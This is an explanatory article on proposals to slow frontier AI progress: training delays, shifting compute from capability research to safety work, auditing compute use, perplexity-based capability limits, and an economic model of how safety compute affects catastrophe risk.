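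The AI Futures Project calculated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland attributes this to Anthropic delaying the training run without stopping its R&D. Researchers can keep improving algorithms, training data and reinforcement learning, so the run in January can use better methods than one in November could have. Two and a half days is about 6% of six weeks, so the calculation implies that the company loses only about 6% of the progress it would have made in that time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

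The two figures also measure different delays. One training run starts six weeks later, while AI becomes dangerous two to three days later. The team securing that run's weights and preparing to align the model gets at least six more weeks, but researchers working on problems they must solve before dangerous capabilities arrive gain only a few days.

The same group calculates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait applies to each new frontier model, so it repeatedly slows the process of better AI helping to produce still better AI. But research continues during the wait, because staff can keep using the previous model. A wait of 60 to 90 days,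 which Amodei proposes as law, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

OpenAI has also slowed down temporarily. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause did not delay its products for long.

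Neither company can stop the other from using a delay to get ahead. Altman told the September conference that it would be dangerous for a company to refuse to slow down unless its competitors do, Huxiu reports. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been in private talks for several weeks and had begun to discuss a permanent industry safety body.

### Moving compute from capability research to customers

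A company could slow capability research more by giving it less compute, and Larsen and Dean explain how outsiders might verify this. In their example, a company that is not pacing uses 66% of its compute for capability research, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training material. With pacing, capability research gets 20% and customers get 51%, leaving 29% for safeguards, other research and idle chips, up from 15%. The company would keep earning money from its chips, so it would lose less than if it switched them off.

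Tadepalli's formula for software progress implies that cutting capability research's share of compute from 66% to 20%, with research labour unchanged, would slow progress to about 58% of its former speed. The real effect could be larger because AI agents do much of the labour, and they need compute too. However, total compute is growing. If it doubles every six months, 20% of the total after about ten months will be as much compute as 66% is now. Capability research would still be slower than without the limit, but it would speed up again unless its share kept falling.

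The company would log every job it runs, including the chips, the person responsible, and the code or data. It would then classify each job as capability research or not and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. An outside auditor would check the results.

Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says are not capability research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be included. If 10% of the compute reported as going to other work went to disguised capability research, the sample would have a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, chance of including at least one disguised project. Readers would still have to recognise it from the description.

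Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. Such a company might, for example, rent compute elsewhere or label capability research as safety work. They believe extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even in that case. They also want companies to report through a channel with legal penalties for false statements, so that chief executives have a reason to check the figures themselves.

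Lifland prefers compute limits like these to Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Auditors would find it difficult to trace what chips are doing, but Amodei's approach would require them to judge whether a model is safe enough, and experts still disagree about how to do that.

### OpenAI's limits based on perplexity

OpenAI proposes limiting how capable models become, as measured by a number called perplexity. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested how to measure capability. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most of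 a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other training methods mainly make use of that intelligence.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Then:

loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, according to The Rupture Brief. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they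 could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific goal.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he publishes Anthropic's own figures. But each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic.

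Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In Kaplan's example, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". Hubinger's concerns about training models on long tasks in the real world support his warning.

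A limit on loss could miss much of the progress in AI capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss in OpenAI's data hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining has improved a lot since GPT-5.3, so a limit would matter more now. Mowshowitz still considers loss a useful measure and notes that Cotra calls it a natural one for setting limits.

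In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit might slow progress. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a fixed limit, or 16 to 34 months across the interval. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could achieve, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into other methods.

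### Gan's model of who should pay

None of these limits determines how much compute safety research should get, or where that compute should come from. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines these questions in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), using a mathematical model of a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The company starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

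In the baseline, a company that halves the share of its compute used for capability research finishes that research only 4.1 months late. Research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so the research still runs at 71% of its former speed. The company also does more of the work later, when it has more compute. If total compute were not growing, the delay would be 7.5 months.

The danger at any moment is:

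hazard = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up every month that models of a given capability exist, because they have more opportunities to cause harm. Step risk comes from each increase in capability, however quickly it happens. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, about 0.69, to S halves the hazard from then on, so early discoveries protect against more of the danger than late ones. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe, which here means losing control of AI permanently, is:

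P = 1 − e^(−H)

Moving compute from serving customers to safety research leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged but gives customers less service. Moving it from capability research instead allows more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new capability arrives, but the world spends longer exposed to the state risk at each level, and customers wait longer for better models. Gan looks for the policy that reduces risk most without reducing the service customers would have received during the 18 months by more than 11.5%.

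| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

When the compute for safety research is used matters more here than where it comes from. Early in the period, the company has less compute and weaker models, so taking a percentage point of compute from customers reduces their service by less, and the knowledge gained reduces nearly all the later risk. Safety's share of compute returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level. This policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capability research. If the probability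 at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases, it roughly halves the total hazard H.

Capability research should also give up some compute if customers can use less than 63.5% of total compute once the work is finished. If customers can immediately use all the compute that had gone to capability research, a delay hurts them a lot, and they do better to give up some of their own compute now. If they cannot use any more than before, a delay hurts them little.

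The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. This may already be true at Anthropic. Its accounts show that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. But the remainder also covers free users and internal use, so capability research's share could still be below 64%.

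All these probabilities are calculated from assumed risks, so they are not estimates of the real ones. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also gave a figure of 40% for a more cautious approach. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The model cannot provide evidence that a pause would work, because Gan built it on the assumption that one would. It also includes only one company, and represents rivals by limiting the delay to any capability to 12 months.

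If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would increase the risk, because the extra months of exposure to dangerous models would outweigh what researchers learned in that time.
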